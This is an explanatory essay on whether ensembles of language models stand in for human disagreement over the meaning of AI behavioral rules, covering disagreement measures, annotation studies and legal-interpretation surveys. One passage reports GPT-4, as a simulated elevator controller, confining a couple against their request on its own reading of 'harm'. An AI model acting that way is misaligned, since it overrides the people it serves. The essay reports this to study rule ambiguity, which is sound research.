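# Do language model ensembles stand in faithfully for human disagreement over what a rule means?

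## Rules, readers and measures of disagreement

A behavioral rule is a sentence in natural language that states what an agent, human or AI, must or must not do. A case is a situation or response that someone applies the rule to, and a verdict is one reader's judgment of whether the case complies with the rule. Two careful readers can give opposite verdicts on the same case because they read the rule differently. For instance, one reader of "minimize harm" may count only physical injury as harm, while another also counts damage to a reputation.

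Researchers have begun to estimate how much room a rule leaves for different readings by asking several language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, to apply it and counting how often their verdicts differ. The method is inexpensive, but whether it reproduces human disagreement depends a good deal on what counts as "the same disagreement".

### Why anyone counts verdicts

AI companies write down how their models should behave and then use the text in training. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known procedure, Anthropic's Constitutional AI. A model answers a request that may be harmful, a copy of the model criticizes the answer in light of a principle drawn at random from a list, and the first model revises the answer. In a later phase, a model judges which of two answers better fits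 a randomly drawn principle, and developers use those judgments as the reward signal for further training. The judging model's reading of the principle therefore shapes the trained model, and no step checks whether another reasonable reader would have judged differently.

Anthropic has since replaced its list of standalone principles with a longer document that explains the reasons behind them. Its model Claude still uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible responses.

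Written rules are also used as a grading standard. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) test OpenAI's models against the Model Spec, the company's public description of intended behavior, with 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses. An automated grader scores each response from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or a 7 counts as compliant. The grader also gets a short rubric for each prompt. Guo and Wolfe write that the rubric makes grading more accurate in practice, though in theory the Spec should suffice without it.

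To show what can go wrong, He and colleagues put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. A couple who seemed unaware of a deadly outbreak and a lockdown asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in for their own safety, then later released them on the grounds that longer confinement would do more harm than good. Both decisions depend on a reading of "harm" that the law permits but does not require.

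OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and more widely deployed, and it lists rival reasonable interpretations among the company's reasons for revising the text. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) presents a version that is built around five underlying values and relies more on the model's judgment where instructions don't cover a case. Broad value terms probably leave readers more room to differ than narrow prohibitions do.

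People are the obvious readers to ask, but polling them is slow and expensive. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) polled U.S. adults on 20 university speech policies they had drafted, each applied to 20 real campus controversies. Each participant judged all 20 cases under two policies, took a median of 18 minutes and earned $6. Every policy needed 30 readers, so covering 400 pairs of policy and case took 300 people, $1,800 in payments and roughly 90 hours of work. The study by He and colleagues screened 56 rules on 1,000 chatbot conversations, or 56,000 pairs. At the same rates, a human poll of that size would cost about $250,000 and take 12,600 hours, and anyone who reworded a rule would have to poll again.

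### Ways to build a model panel

A model panel is a set of model verdicts on the same case. Researchers have several ways to get verdicts that can differ:

- They can put one question to one model several times and let the randomness in its text generation produce different answers, as Guo and Wolfe do when they draw five scores per response (they keep only the median, which throws the spread away).
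- Rewording the prompt can change the answer too, and Dong and colleagues use a minimal version of this when they ask both whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it.
- A persona prompt tells the model to judge as a particular kind of person; Dong and colleagues had one model invent stakeholders in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and a second model judge as each of them.
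- Interpretive instructions tell the model how to read, and He and colleagues wrote twelve, among them a narrow approach that parallels textualism in law and a broad one that parallels purposivism, which reads a statute by its aim.
- Finally, the panel can consist of different models, such as the five open-source models that He and colleagues used as judges.

The two research groups also have different readers in mind. Dong and colleagues want a diverse and broadly representative sample of people with a stake in the policy. He and colleagues want "reasonable interpreters", whose way of reading must rely on the rule's text, have legal or practical support and be free of contradiction. A panel could represent one of these sets of readers well and still represent the other badly.

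### Entropy and Gini impurity

The spread of a set of verdicts is how divided it is, and two measures are in common use. Let p be the share of readers who find that the case complies. Gini impurity is

2p(1 − p),

which is the probability that two readers drawn at random give conflicting verdicts. The first reader says "complies" and the second "breaks" with probability p(1 − p), and the opposite order is just as likely. The value is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 at an even split. Ecologists use the same quantity from the other side. Simpson's index, as Tiffeau-Mayer (2023), in *Unbiased estimation of sampling variance for Simpson's diversity index*, defines it, is the probability that two random individuals belong to the same species, and Gini impurity is one minus that.

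Shannon entropy, which He and colleagues use, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

for two possible verdicts. It expresses in bits how uncertain an observer would be about the verdict of a randomly chosen reader, from 0 under full agreement to 1 at an even split. The measures are close relatives: Yu and Miao (2026), in *Berry-Esseen bounds for estimators of entropy and diversity indices on countable alphabets*, note that a family of entropies due to Alfréd Rényi includes both Shannon's entropy and Simpson's index as special cases.

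When a case has two possible verdicts, entropy and Gini impurity always rank splits in the same order. They can rank rules differently, because researchers score a rule by averaging over cases and entropy gives more weight to small minorities. Suppose readers split evenly on one case under rule X and agree completely on another, while under rule Y they split 87 to 13 on both. Rule X is more disputed by average Gini impurity (0.25 against 0.23), but rule Y is more disputed by average entropy (0.56 against 0.50).

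### Three kinds of match

In a made-up example, a hundred people and five models judge two cases under the rule "the assistant must not give medical advice". In case A, the assistant names a painkiller that would suit a user's headache. In case B, it explains how vaccines work.

| | People | Gini | Entropy | Models | Gini | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 60 breaks, 40 complies | 0.48 | 0.97 | 4 breaks, 1 complies | 0.32 | 0.72 |
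| Case B | 5 breaks, 95 complies | 0.095 | 0.29 | 0 breaks, 5 complies | 0 | 0 |

The models rank the two cases correctly by level of disagreement but understate the disagreement in both. Their answers are good enough to identify which case needs a clearer rule, but they underestimate how many users will object to a ruling on case A and leave out the five people who object to the vaccine explanation.

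A panel matches people in location if it is most divided on the cases that divide people most, and in size if it is as divided on a case as people are. The five models match people in location but not in size.

If a panel of 100 model verdicts replaces the five models, and 40 verdicts are that case A breaks the rule while 60 are that it complies, the Gini impurity is 0.48 and the entropy is 0.97, the same as the human figures. But most people think the assistant broke the rule, while most of the panel's verdicts are that it did not. Neither measure reflects this reversal, because both formulas give the same value when p and 1 − p are swapped. The panel does not match human disagreement in content, which would require it to contain the rival readings people hold, in similar proportions.

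Equal verdict shares also do not show that people and panel read the rule the same way, because a reading yields verdicts across many cases. Suppose that in a further case, C, the assistant tells a tired user to go to bed earlier, and that people and panel both split 60 to 40 against the assistant on A and again on C. Among the people, the same 60 condemn both answers and the other 40 condemn neither, so the population holds a strict reading and a lenient one. In the panel, 20 members condemn both, 40 condemn only A and 40 condemn only C. The panel matches the people on each case, yet none of its members holds the lenient reading. A researcher would notice this only by comparing each reader's verdicts across cases. The human poll by Dong and colleagues allows that comparison, since each participant judged all 20 cases under a policy, but a score computed case by case discards the information.

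If a panel held the same readings as people, in the same proportions, it would split as they do on every case. It would therefore match both the size of each dispute and the order of cases from least to most disputed. But evidence that a panel picks out the contested cases does not show that it gets the size of the disputes right, and evidence that it gets the size right does not show that it holds the same readings as people. Dong and colleagues claim only that their scores are meaningful relative to one another. The moderate rank correlation they found between simulated and human readers concerns the order of whole policies, which is a coarser measure than the order of cases.

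### What five verdicts can show

Part of the shortfall in the table comes from arithmetic rather than from the language models. The formula 2p(1 − p), applied to a panel's own shares, gives the probability that two verdicts drawn with replacement will differ. With n readers, both draws pick the same reader one time in n, and the verdicts then necessarily match. The expected raw value is therefore (n − 1)/n times the true one. On average, it understates disagreement by 20 percent with five readers, about 3 percent with thirty and 1 percent with a hundred.

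Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects the bias and raises the five models' score from 0.32 to 0.40. Counting pairs also gives 0.40, because a panel that splits 4–1 contains ten pairs of models, four of which disagree. Simpson, after whom the index is named, published the equivalent estimator in 1949, and Tiffeau-Mayer recommends it over the raw formula, which is severely biased in small samples. Entropy is also biased in small samples and needs its own corrections. Yu and Miao analyze two widely used ones, the Miller–Madow and jackknife estimators.

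The correction is right on average but crude for any single case. Five verdicts can yield only three corrected values, 0, 0.40 and 0.60, and the last is higher than any real two-way split can reach. Because the correction is a multiplication, a unanimous panel always scores 0. If five people were drawn at random from a large population with the table's proportions, they would agree unanimously on case B 77 percent of the time. On case A they would split 4–1, in either direction, about a third of the time, and in 32 percent of draws their majority would contradict the population's. Five people could therefore easily have given the same verdicts as the five models in the table. To show that models understate human disagreement or reverse the human majority, a researcher needs many cases or a much larger panel.

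Panel size also distorts a simpler statistic, the share of cases on which at least one reader dissents. He et al. found that for 20 of their 56 rules, at least one of five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. If opinion were split 95 to 5, a panel of five would contain a dissenter 23 percent of the time and a panel of thirty 79 percent, so comparing these shares across panels of different sizes means little.

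The correction also assumes that the verdicts are independent draws from one population. For a model panel, that population is a hypothetical, infinite set of similar models, so the corrected 0.40 estimates the spread among such models rather than among people. Independence is also doubtful. He and colleagues describe their five judges as independently trained, but two are Qwen models and two are Gemma models. Multiplying by 5/4 corrects for the small number of readers, but it can't add a reading that none of them would adopt.

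### Undecided readers and opposed readers

A 60/40 split can come from sixty people who are sure the assistant broke the rule and forty who are sure it did not, or from a hundred people who are all unsure and lean slightly toward "breaks". Gini impurity is 0.48 in both cases.

DELTA, the measure that Dong and colleagues propose, separates the two sources. Each reader answers two questions, whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. A reader who answers that the case is permitted and not prohibited scores 1, one who answers that it is prohibited and not permitted scores 0, and any other combination of answers scores 0.5. Their example is the policy "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student who uses AI to quiz herself on course material. The policy neither prohibits this nor affirmatively permits it, so a reader may answer no to both questions and score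 0.5. Dong and colleagues interpret reader k's score, xₖ, as the probability that this reader would return a favorable verdict.

With ℓ readers, a mean score x̄ and a variance s² of the scores across readers, the disagreement on a case is

4x̄(1 − x̄) = (4/ℓ) Σ xₖ(1 − xₖ) + 4s².

The left side is the Gini impurity, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1. The sum on the right measures conflict within readers, which is how much each would disagree with their own verdict if they judged again. The variance term measures the extra conflict that arises because readers differ from one another.

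If every reader scores 0.5, the variance is zero, each xₖ(1 − xₖ) is 0.25, and the total of 1 comes entirely from within readers. If half the readers score 1 and half score 0, nobody is undecided, the variance is 0.25, and the total of 1 comes entirely from between readers. Real polls will mostly fall between these extremes. If four readers in ten score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, the total is 0.96, with 0.40 from within readers and 0.56 from between them.

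Anyone revising a rule has reason to care whether readers' individual uncertainty or the disagreement between them is larger. Dong and colleagues cite Judgment Sieve, a 2023 workflow by Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang that measured the two separately. Giving readers more context reduced their individual uncertainty, and letting them deliberate reduced the disagreement between them. Applying the same treatment to everything tended to improve one and worsen the other.

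A weakness of DELTA's measure of the within-reader part is that it gives the same score, 0.5, to a reader who cannot decide and to one who is certain that the policy has no bearing on the case, because the certain reader answers no to both questions. For example, one of the 20 policies reads, in full, "The university affirms its commitment to truth", and one of the 20 cases is an unapproved student "die-in" over a COVID-19 reopening plan. If everyone agreed that this policy does not address the protest, DELTA would record the maximum possible disagreement.

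How a researcher collects verdicts also determines which part of the spread can appear. When each reader gives a single yes or no, every xₖ is 1 or 0, the within-reader term is zero, and hesitation appears as a difference between readers. The same happens when five different models each answer once. When one model is sampled five times, all the spread is within a single reader. A researcher who compared those samples with a poll in which a hundred people each answered once would be comparing one model's wavering with a mixture of human wavering and firm disagreement between people, and the two totals could match by accident.

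## How people disagree about what a rule covers

Testing whether a model panel matches human disagreement requires first measuring how people disagree. Researchers in two fields have done this. Language technology researchers have long paid annotators, most of them crowd workers hired online, to label sentences, and have argued about what to do when the labels conflict. More recently, legal scholars have begun asking members of the public what the words in statutes and contracts cover. The legal surveys are closer to behavioral rules, but the largest annotation studies have more judgments per item, so they provide better evidence of whether a split between readers is real.

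### The case against a single true label

Developers usually test a language system against a "gold standard", a set of examples, each with one supposedly correct label. The label comes from a majority vote among annotators or, often, from a single annotator. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue that questions about meaning often have no single correct label.

In Aroyo and Welty's experiments, people chose which relation a medical sentence expresses between two terms. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. Annotators split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence that says DDT was used in World War II, when antibiotics were scarce, to control the insects that carry typhus. A reader can infer that antibiotics treat typhus, since their scarcity was a reason to control the insects, but the sentence doesn't say so.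 Aroyo and Welty take the split as a sign that the sentence is vague and would give it less weight in training.

People usually try to fix low agreement by writing longer instructions. Aroyo and Welty found that detailed guidelines do raise agreement, but only by pushing annotators into answers they may not believe. One set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to mark a sentence about Monica Lewinsky leaving the capital to escape its chaos as locating her in the capital. Anyone who attaches a rubric to a behavioral rule, as Guo and Wolfe do for their automated grader, runs the same risk. The rubric may make verdicts converge without making the rule any less open to interpretation.

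Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep annotators' disagreements as data instead of resolving them by majority vote. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses the term "human label variation" for plausible variation in annotation, whether it comes from an ambiguous item, an unsure annotator, a genuine difference of opinion or a question with several right answers. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the competing views cannot all be right. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adds that researchers need to know why people's labels divide, as well as how. Practice has been slower to change. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published at seven venues between 2020 and 2025, and describe a "consensus trap" in which annotation projects treat disagreement as technical noise.

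### Splits that persist as judgments are added

One could reply to the perspectivists that annotators get tired or careless, and that their mistakes will cancel out if there are enough annotators. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this reply in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using natural language inference. In this task, the annotator reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether it makes a second sentence, the hypothesis, true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). Applying a rule is similar, with the rule and the case as the premise and "this breaks the rule" as the hypothesis.

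Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and showed every pair to 50 crowd workers, who moved a slider between "definitely not true" and "definitely true". After the researchers removed unreliable workers and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 judgments each. If people differed only through noise, the judgments on a pair should form one cluster around the right answer, with a wider spread for harder pairs. To test this, the researchers fitted two models to most of the judgments on each pair, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several, and checked which better predicted ten judgments they had held back.

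For 20 percent of the pairs, the flexible model found a second cluster that held more than a fifth of the weight. One of these disputed pairs depends on whether swatting something has to be forceful. The extra clusters generally improved predictions for people whose answers were not used in the fitting, which means that the second opinion also appeared among them. Stable rival readings are therefore common in this material, although a single cluster was enough for most pairs.

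Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 judgments on each of 4,645 items. The majority label from these judgments differed from the old majority label in about 23 percent of all items. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, remains a standard reference for human disagreement, and recent papers such as *SHALA-LLM* (2026) use it.

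That figure partly reflects how the items were chosen and first labeled. In one of the three sets, where the label changed for 10.6 percent of items, the old label had come from a single annotation. For the other two, Nie and colleagues deliberately picked items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and there the label changed for 25.0 and 31.8 percent. If annotators choose between two labels and a share q of the population favors the less popular one, a 3–2 vote goes to that label with probability q. A typical minority of 25 to 32 percent would therefore be enough to produce about the change that Nie and colleagues saw. As a share of the full collections from which they drew the two sets, the changed labels come to 3.8 and 5.1 percent.

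A 3–2 vote among five annotators doesn't reliably show how a larger group would divide. Three of five original annotators had said that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said that this doesn't follow. Three of five had also said that a person gliding under a huge parachute is falling to safety, and the 100 new annotators split 50 to 50. Unanimity among five is not fully reliable either. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 labels on each of 100 items on which the original five annotators had all agreed, and the average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 for the contested items from the same source.

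### Why readers differ

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined 510 items and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories, which fall into three classes.

The first class of disagreement comes from uncertainty about what the sentence means. In one item, a speaker complains that a place is not large enough and that about forty thousand people squeezed in to watch a baseball game. Asked whether it follows that the place "doesn't hold many people", three annotators said yes and two said that the text contradicts it. Readers could judge "many" against the size of the crowd that wanted to get in or against the size of crowds in general. A rule against "excessive" detail would divide readers in the same way.

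In the second class, the instructions leave something open. One premise says that Nur Jahan built a monument for her father, who served as Mughal prime minister, and the hypothesis says that her husband was prime minister. Of 100 annotators, 31 saw a contradiction, 45 were neutral and 24 thought the hypothesis followed. The answer depends partly on whether both sentences refer to the same term of office, and the instructions didn't tell annotators what to assume. The third class is annotator behavior, such as a habit of ignoring small additions. When a hypothesis repeated a statistic from the premise and added "said the report", 97 of 100 annotators accepted it, although the premise mentions no report.

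Someone revising a behavioral rule would respond differently to each class. They could reword the rule to remove an unclear standard, but a gap in the instructions is a defect of the poll and gives them little information about the rule.

Some disagreement arises because people have trouble picturing any scenario other than the first one that comes to mind. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) explains the splits among its annotators this way, and suggests that they would reach a consensus if they could tell each other what they had pictured. Disagreement of this kind looks like a clash of readings when answers are counted, but discussion might resolve it.

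Readers may also disagree because they lack context and fill in the missing details differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this by asking for the same kind of judgment about words, sentences and paragraphs. Disagreement rose with the amount of context, with a rating variance of 0.34 for words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. Longer texts are also more tiring, and fatigue alone would widen the spread. But fatigue should not create separate clusters of ratings, and the evidence for separate clusters was also stronger for sentences and paragraphs than for words. In the Judgment Sieve study, by contrast, more context made individual readers less uncertain. The two results are compatible, because an added detail can make each reader surer of a different answer.

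### One reader, several readings

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, asked whether people who choose different labels understand the sentence differently. Nine crowd workers labeled each of a set of ambiguous sentence pairs. For the premise "John and Anna are married" and the hypothesis that they are not a couple, five workers chose neutral and four chose contradiction. The workers then saw possible interpretations of the ambiguous sentence, marked the ones they found plausible, and labeled the pair again under each. When the premise was interpreted as "married to each other", all nine chose contradiction.

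Across the ambiguous items, agreement rose from 0.12 to 0.67 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On average, 93.7 percent of workers accepted every genuine interpretation of a sentence. Most could see both meanings and had picked one because the form allowed only one answer.

The workers were lenient, though, and also accepted 46.7 percent of the decoys, which Liu and colleagues had made by machine-translating the sentence into Yorùbá and back. Some decoys were probably fair paraphrases, but the 93.7 percent figure likely overstates how many people would have noticed the second meaning unprompted. The rise in agreement is the firmer result. It implies that a poll that allows only one answer can make people look split into opposed camps when nearly all of them recognize the ambiguity.

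### Telling errors from defensible readings

Plank defines errors as differences caused by things such as lapses of attention, and calls separating them from real variation an important and largely overlooked challenge. Researchers have several methods that partly do this.

Nie and colleagues tested annotators on examples that more than 95 percent of people had labeled the same way. Applicants had to get five easy ones right, then score at least 75 percent on 10 to 12 more. After that, about one in ten of the items they labeled was a hidden test. For two of the three sets, about 40 percent of applicants failed the entry test. This screening removes people who don't understand the task or don't try, without penalizing anyone's opinion on a contested item. It may also narrow the range of opinion somewhat, because annotators who missed a test item saw the "correct" label and so learned how the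 majority uses the categories.

Comparing annotators with one another is riskier. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski dropped 14 workers whose ratings correlated poorly with other people's, a test that can exclude careful workers with an unusual but consistent reading as well as careless ones. Aroyo and Welty reduce this risk by setting aside the least clear sentences before they score anyone, and by labeling a worker as low quality only if that person keeps disagreeing with the crowd and also fails to agree with any other individual. A minority reading survives this filter if at least a few people share it, but someone who is alone in a defensible reading still looks like a low-quality worker.

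Replication, as in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's held-back judgments, can help show whether a group of answers reflects carelessness. If a second cluster of answers reappears among new people, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Replication can't classify a single odd verdict, so a researcher has to ask the person who gave it for a reason or look at how they judged other cases.

### Uncertainty, disagreement and difficulty

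In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) distinguish three properties that researchers often treat as one. Uncertainty is randomness or noise in the data that a better model could not remove. Disagreement is division among annotators. Difficulty is whatever makes an item hard to classify, such as a need for outside knowledge. People confuse the three partly because an item that can reasonably take two labels tends to score high on all of them. Another reason is that researchers often use the entropy of the labels to measure both uncertainty and disagreement.

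Difficulty, disagreement and uncertainty need not occur together when people interpret a rule. A tax provision with six nested exceptions may be so difficult that half of its readers miss the one right answer, but they would stop disagreeing if someone worked through it with them. The question "Is a canoe a vehicle?" is easy to understand and still divides people. In a third case, every reader might be hesitant but lean the same way, so a yes-or-no poll would record consensus.

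Mickus and colleagues tested how closely difficulty for language models tracks human disagreement. They measured difficulty in several ways, including how many models got an item wrong and how late in training they learned it, and compared the results with the entropy of the ChaosNLI labels. The rank correlation never exceeded 0.44 on one half of the data or 0.20 on the other. Difficulty for models is therefore a poor guide to which cases people dispute. A panel of models can split because some of them make mistakes, and that split would not represent rival readings.

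### Is a canoe a vehicle?

In law, the ordinary meaning of a text is what its words would communicate to ordinary people. Judges often rely on it and usually determine it from dictionaries, their own intuition or patterns of word use. *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"* (2022) describes how scholars have begun to check the judges' conclusions by surveying the public.

*Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia 2020) starts from a rule that legal theorists have debated for decades, "no vehicles in the park". In the most informative round of its survey, 201 crowd workers, 232 students at three elite American law schools and 96 U.S. judges answered yes or no to whether each of 25 things, from a car to a zip line, is a vehicle. About a third of each group relied on their own understanding of the word. The others used a dictionary definition or a sample of word-use data, with a made-up word, "ailac",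 in place of "vehicle".

| Item | Judges who call it a vehicle | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 100% | 0 |
| Horse-drawn carriage | about 83% | 0.28 |
| Airplane | between 50% and 75% | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Wooden canoe | about 50% | 0.50 |
| Pair of crutches | 8% | 0.15 |

These percentages are for the judges who relied on their own understanding. Tobia reports those for the bus, the canoe and the crutches directly, and those for the carriage and the airplane follow from error rates in the same article. The crowd workers and law students answered similarly, including an even split on the canoe. Legal training evidently does little to reduce disagreement over what "vehicle" means.

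A definition does not settle the disagreement either. Participants who worked from a single short dictionary definition of the word, as a means of carrying or transporting something, still disagreed about zip lines, pogo sticks and drones. The definition had moved the disagreement from canoes and skateboards to these less typical cases, and something similar may happen when a developer adds a definition to a behavioral rule.

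Tobia also found a hint that the rival readings are a broad, technical sense of the word and a narrower, prototypical one. In a separate round, 82 people rated ten things on whether each is "technically" a vehicle and whether it is a "prototypical" one. Across the ten, the share of people who had called a thing a vehicle correlated at 0.99 with the technical ratings and at 0.72 with the prototypical ones. When asked only whether something is a vehicle, people seem to use the broad sense. Tobia suggests that a rule's wording can favor one sense. A ban on "any and all vehicles" plausibly covers bicycles, while a ban on "cars, trucks, and other vehicles" may cover only things that resemble cars and trucks.

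The survey did not ask whether someone who carries a canoe through the park breaks the rule. A person could well call a canoe a vehicle and still answer no, because they think the rule exists to keep the paths safe and quiet.

### The letter of a rule and its purpose

In experiments on rule violation, participants receive a rule, the reason for it, and a set of cases in which the wording and the reason sometimes conflict. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, describe a rule that forbids shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean.

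| A visitor enters | By the letter | By the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| in dirty boots | broken | broken |
| barefoot, with clean feet | kept | kept |
| in brand-new shoes | broken | kept |
| barefoot, with very dirty feet | kept | broken |

Nunes and colleagues collected judgments from 115 people on four rules: no shoes inside, no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park and no shooting of wild animals. Each participant read 16 cases and rated how far they agreed that the person in the story had broken the rule. Both the letter of the rule and its purpose affected the ratings. Half of the design used stories from an earlier study, and the other half used new stories with the same structure. Violating the letter raised the ratings by about 3.1 points in the old stories and 2.8 in the new ones, so people gave the rule's wording slightly less weight because the researchers had told the stories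 differently.

The letter and the purpose each yield a verdict on every case, so they are good candidates for readings in the strict sense. A strict reader of the letter condemns the visitor in new shoes and excuses the one with dirty feet, and a strict reader of the purpose does the reverse. Average effects can't show whether a population is made up of these two kinds of people or of people who all weigh both considerations and might condemn both visitors or neither. Each participant in this design judged all 16 cases, so the raw data could show which kind of population it is.

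*Statutory Interpretation from the Outside* (Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, 2022) tested whether ordinary readers follow the linguistic canons, the rules of thumb that courts use to interpret statutes. The study recruited 4,500 people and a sample of law students.

### Readers overestimate how many agree with them

Insurance contracts are a useful intermediate case between single words and whole rules, because someone has to apply a clause to an event and money depends on the verdict. In *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023) wrote 46 scenarios in three versions each, for 138 items. In one scenario, Tom's home policy covers "damage from wind speeds of at least 55 mph". In the version meant to be clearly covered, a strong wind damages his roof. In the version meant to be clearly excluded, the wind is blowing, but Tom damages the roof himself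 when his phone startles him and he drops a toolbox. In the version meant to be controversial, the wind drives waves against the house and the waves do the damage, so the verdict depends on how direct a cause "from" requires.

Waldon and colleagues kept the answers of 1,338 Americans, who each judged three items, or about 29 readers per item. In the clearly covered versions, 89 percent said that the policy covered the claim, while 72 percent said that it did not in the clearly excluded versions. Many readers apparently leaned toward the policyholder, so sympathy for one outcome can affect a verdict as well as the meaning of the words. Answers also varied widely between items. In a few scenarios, including one about escaping water, all three versions drew nearly the same answers. The researchers concluded that they had misjudged how clear their texts were.

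Participants made the same mistake when they guessed how many out of 100 people would share their answer. On the controversial items, they overestimated agreement by 15 percentage points on average. Their guesses rose by only about two points for every ten-point increase in actual agreement, and on some items where nearly everyone agreed, they slightly underestimated the consensus. Participants who chose "can't decide" greatly overestimated how many others would be undecided.

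Psychologists call this tendency the false consensus effect. Waldon and colleagues were following up a 2008 study by Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson. That study used four test items about the terms "pollution" and "earth movement", and found the effect among both laypeople and judges. Readers were roughly evenly split on whether the insurance applied, but tended to believe that they were in the majority.

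A developer who rereads a rule and finds it clear has therefore learned little about whether others will agree. *Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), by Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani, surveyed nearly 1,000 law students about disputed statutes. The students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers about whether a text was ambiguous in their own minds, but that bias disappeared when they were asked whether ordinary readers would disagree about it. Predicting disagreement thus seems to be the more neutral question, but the answers are still prone to false consensus, because people overestimate how many others share their reading. Counting verdicts from many readers avoids both problems, and a model panel could too if its verdicts resemble people's.

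### Limits of the human standard

These studies sampled a narrow range of people. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recruited crowd workers in five English-speaking countries, and Waldon and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States. Tobia wrote to about 700 judges, and 96 completed the survey. Three differently trained groups of Americans agree about "vehicle". Their agreement is reassuring for plain nouns, but it is weak evidence about people elsewhere or about a morally loaded word like "harm".

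Expertise can also change how people read without making them agree. When Aroyo and Welty gave their sentences to medical experts, the experts agreed on only 30 percent of them. The experts were also more likely than the crowd to find a relation that the sentence didn't express, because they knew it to be true. For example, they marked hemophilia as the cause of a joint disease when the sentence said only that a physician identified "the relationship" between the two. A poll of specialists would therefore set a different standard from a poll of the public, and a panel could match either one.

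Most polls about rules are also small. If the population is evenly split, the share who say yes will fall between about 32 and 68 percent in 95 of 100 polls of 29 readers. A ten-point difference between a model panel and such a poll on one item does not show a mismatch, since a second poll of people could easily differ from the first by as much.

Inattention distorts the figures more systematically. Tobia reports that about 5 percent of each group denied that cars and buses are vehicles (although the article elsewhere says the judges were unanimous about buses), and suggests that a few participants answered randomly or carelessly. If a tenth of respondents pick at random, 5 percent will give the wrong answer on a case where all careful readers agree, and Gini impurity will be 0.095 when it should be 0. The same carelessness doesn't change the Gini impurity of an evenly divided case. As long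 as carelessness is equally common on every case, it inflates disagreement on the clear cases but doesn't change how the cases rank. Human polls are therefore a better standard for testing whether a panel matches the location of disagreement than whether it matches the size, and they are least reliable for size where people nearly agree. A panel that is unanimous about buses may be closer than the poll to what careful people think.

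The answer options can also affect whether a study distinguishes hesitation from firm opinion. Tobia's participants could answer only yes or no, and Nie and colleagues told unsure annotators to pick the best category anyway. Both designs record hesitation as if it were a firm opinion. Waldon and colleagues offered a "can't decide" option. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's slider had a midpoint, but choosing it meant that the first sentence leaves open whether the second is true, and a person can be certain of that.

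Match in content is the hardest to test, because many datasets record only how many annotators chose each label for an item. Plank describes work by Aida Davani and colleagues (2022) that predicts each annotator's labels separately instead of predicting the majority label. This preserves the pattern of one person's answers across items, but it requires knowing which annotator gave which label, and Jiang and de Marneffe point out that researchers often don't release that information.

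## The case that model panels find the disputes people have

The annotators disagreed about whether a ballpark "doesn't hold many people", and the text didn't tell them what to measure "many" against. A language model reading the same sentence has no more information than they did. The argument for model panels generalizes from examples like this one. If the wording leaves a gap, every competent reader will encounter it, and language models learned those words from the way people use them. Models should therefore split more often on the cases that split people, even if they differ from people in other ways.

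The argument also predicts that rules which divide people more will divide models more, and that rewording that settles a dispute in one group will tend to settle it in the other. The human evidence is strongest for the prediction about cases and weakest for the one about rewording.

### Models as reasonable interpreters

He and colleagues provide the theory behind the method. They estimate how ambiguous a rule is in a particular case from the entropy of reasonable interpreters' verdicts on that case. They use five models in place of those interpreters, arguing that the models lean toward different readings by default.

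To check those leanings, the researchers had each model judge conversations under a rule three times: without guidance, when told to read the rule narrowly, and when told to read it broadly. Where the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which one the unguided verdict matched. All five models leaned toward the broad reading overall, some more strongly than others, but the lean changed with the rule. Most read a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism narrowly, while the broad reading dominated completely on a rule about minimizing existential risks to humanity.

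A second experiment suggests that these differences in approach cause part of the disagreement. On the five rules that divided the panel most, the models generally disagreed less when they all received the same interpretive instruction, though for some rules only a few of the twelve instructions helped. If the splits had been random errors, a shared way of reading should have made little difference. The contrast between narrow and broad readings also resembles the one between a rule's letter and its purpose, which affects how people judge violations. The models' shared lean toward broad readings is less reassuring, because the count cannot include a reading that no model adopts by default.

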